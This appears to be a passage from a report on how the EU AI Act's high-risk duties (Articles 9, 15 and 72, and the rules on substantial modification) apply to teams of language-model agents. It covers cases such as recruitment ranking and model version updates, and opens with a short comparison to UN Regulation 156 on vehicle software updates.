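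UN Regulation No. 156 requires carmakers in countries that apply it to have a controlled process for software updates. The manufacturer has to check whether an update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval and, if it does, go back to the approval authority. Only changes to the manufacturer's own vehicle trigger this procedure, so if another carmaker's update changed the traffic around an approved car, in-service monitoring would have to detect the effect.

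### Teams of language-model agents

The EU's AI Act applies across industries and is the closest thing to a certification regime for teams of language-model agents. Its strictest duties cover high-risk uses, such as recruitment, education and critical infrastructure. A team that ranks job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while the refund agents in the previous section probably would not. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved a delay to these duties. Matheson's *EU Parliament Approves Amendments To The AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI used as a safety component in products already covered by EU law.

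For most standalone uses, the provider assesses its own system and signs a declaration of conformity. The provider is the company that develops the system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. An employer that builds a multi-agent recruitment system from commercial language models for its own use can therefore be the provider, even if it trained none of the models.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness throughout their life. The provider has to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics it used, but the Act sets no minimum level. Article 9 also requires testing against suitable metrics and probabilistic thresholds, which the provider chooses in advance.

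For a team of agents, what the provider measures can matter more than the threshold. If one agent extracts applicants' work experience and another scores it, their separate accuracy figures don't determine how often the team is right. The provider should therefore measure the accuracy of the final ranking, on applications like those the employer receives.

Article 15 also requires a high-risk system to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies within it or its environment, particularly those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. It mentions redundancy as one way to achieve this. A backup that uses the same language model would add little, for the reasons given earlier, but the article does not explicitly require a provider to measure how often two agents fail together. Article 72 requires providers to monitor systems after release and, where relevant, to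 analyse their interaction with other AI systems. These provisions would give an authority grounds to ask how the agents affect each other, but they don't specify which tests would be enough.

A substantial modification requires a new assessment. A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it affects compliance and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. When the vendor of a language model releases a new version, the provider of the multi-agent system therefore has to determine whether the update is a substantial modification. The provider could prepare by describing the kinds of model update it expects and the tests, including tests for joint failures, that the whole system must pass after each one. If the vendor can change the model without notice, the provider also needs a way to keep using the old version until those tests are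 complete.
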